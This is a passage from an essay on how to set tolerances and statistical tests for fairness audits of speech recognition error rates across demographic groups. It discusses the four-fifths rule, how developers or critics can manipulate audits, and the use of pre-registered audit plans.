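The tolerance can't be derived from statistics alone. Raes and colleagues chose 25% after discussions with NPO, whose programmes they were testing, and acknowledge that they did not determine the best threshold in advance. The medium model's ratio was 1.27 on formal television and 1.26 over all programmes, so it would have passed on both with a tolerance of 30%. It would still have failed on radio, where the ratio was 1.61.

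Official rules give only limited help. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (EEOC, 1978) generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. In June 2026, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. New York City's 2023 rules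 for automated hiring tools require a yearly independent audit that compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's, but they set no pass mark. The 2024 international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers how to measure and report differences between demographic groups in biometric systems such as face recognition.

The 25% rule is the four-fifths rule applied to errors, because 1.25 is the inverse of 0.8. The result depends heavily on whether the ratio compares errors or successes. On the broadcasts, the medium model got 28.2% of words wrong for men and 22.3% for women, which breaks the rule. The corresponding success rates, 71.8% and 77.7%, have a ratio of 0.92, well above four fifths. Ratios of error rates also become stricter tests as systems improve. Error rates of 2% and 2.6% break the 25% rule, while the large model's 62.6% and 71.4% satisfy it. Raes and colleagues note that,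 judged by the rule alone, the large model was the only fair one on every type of programme, although it got more than two thirds of all the words wrong.

A tolerance in percentage points has the opposite weakness. A limit of 3 points would allow error rates of 1% for one group and 3% for another, a threefold difference. For subtitles, I expect the difference in points to matter more, because it is proportional to the number of extra mistakes on the screen.

 

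Applying any such rule directly to a sample also produces many wrong results, as *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* argued soon after the guidelines appeared. If two groups of 20 applicants each have a 50% chance of selection, then in 46% of samples one group's observed rate will be less than four fifths of the other's. With 2,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 50% and 41%, the rule is satisfied even though the p-value is far below 0.0001. A non-inferiority test with the same tolerance accounts for the sampling uncertainty in the first case and still applies the chosen limit in the second.

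### Choosing tests and groups after the fact

A developer or a critic can get the verdict they want from an honest-looking audit by choosing how to analyze the data after seeing it. In the example with eight people per group, a developer could report the Welch test (p = 0.93) and a critic the Mann-Whitney test (p = 0.010), and each could cite a textbook to defend the choice. A normality check doesn't prevent this, because whoever runs it can also choose the check and how strictly to apply it.

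Group definitions are just as easy to manipulate. Suppose a system's error rate is 10 points higher for one group than for everyone else. If that group makes up a fifth of a broader category, the category's gap is 2 points, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many people per group. A developer can also set the minimum group size just above the size of the worst-served group, so that group isn't tested, or exclude speakers with extreme error rates by calling their recordings faulty. A critic can search through age bands until one gives a significant result.

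A developer can also get a non-significant result by repeating the audit. With 35 people per group, a standard deviation of 15 points and a true gap of 10 points, a single audit misses the gap 20% of the time. If the developer commissions three audits, there is a 49% chance that at least one will find no significant gap, and the developer can publish only that one. Testing the null hypothesis that the gap is intolerable reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A system with a gap exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of passing one audit and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

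Developers may do something similar without any intent to mislead. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, point out that courts use statistical tests to judge, after the fact, whether a practice caused a disparity, while developers who adopt them as fairness metrics use them as a target when building a model. If a developer adjusts a speech recogniser until the gap between two groups of test speakers is no longer significant, some of the improvement will be specific to those speakers. The final audit therefore needs people whose recordings were not used in development.

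The usual remedy is pre-specification, which means publishing the plan before collecting or seeing the data. For an audit of error rates, the plan should fix:

- the error measure, and how the auditor will calculate one rate per person
- the groups, the comparisons between them, and what happens to groups that turn out too small
- the tolerance, with a reason for it, and who has to prove what
- the test, the significance threshold and the family of comparisons
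- the number of people per group, and the rules for excluding recordings or speakers.

The tolerance is the most important item to set early, because an auditor who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any gap count as acceptable. The auditor can still run other analyses, as long as the report labels them as unplanned.

Even with a published plan, a developer can register five audits and report only one. Preventing this requires a public register where every planned audit must have a reported result, or an auditor whom the developer can't replace. A published plan can also be a poor one. If a developer pre-specifies 20 people per group, a test of no gap and a correction for 45 comparisons, the audit will be transparent but almost certain to find no significant gap. Readers can spot this if the plan states the test's power to detect a gap as large as the tolerance.

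A useful second safeguard is to publish each person's error rate, with group labels where privacy allows, so that anyone who distrusts the choice of test can run another. Raes and colleagues published group averages and significance markers for 25 comparisons, which let a reader recalculate the ratios but not the tests. With one rate per speaker, a reader could see whether the medium model's 5.9-point gap on the broadcasts came from many men or a few, and how wide its confidence interval was.
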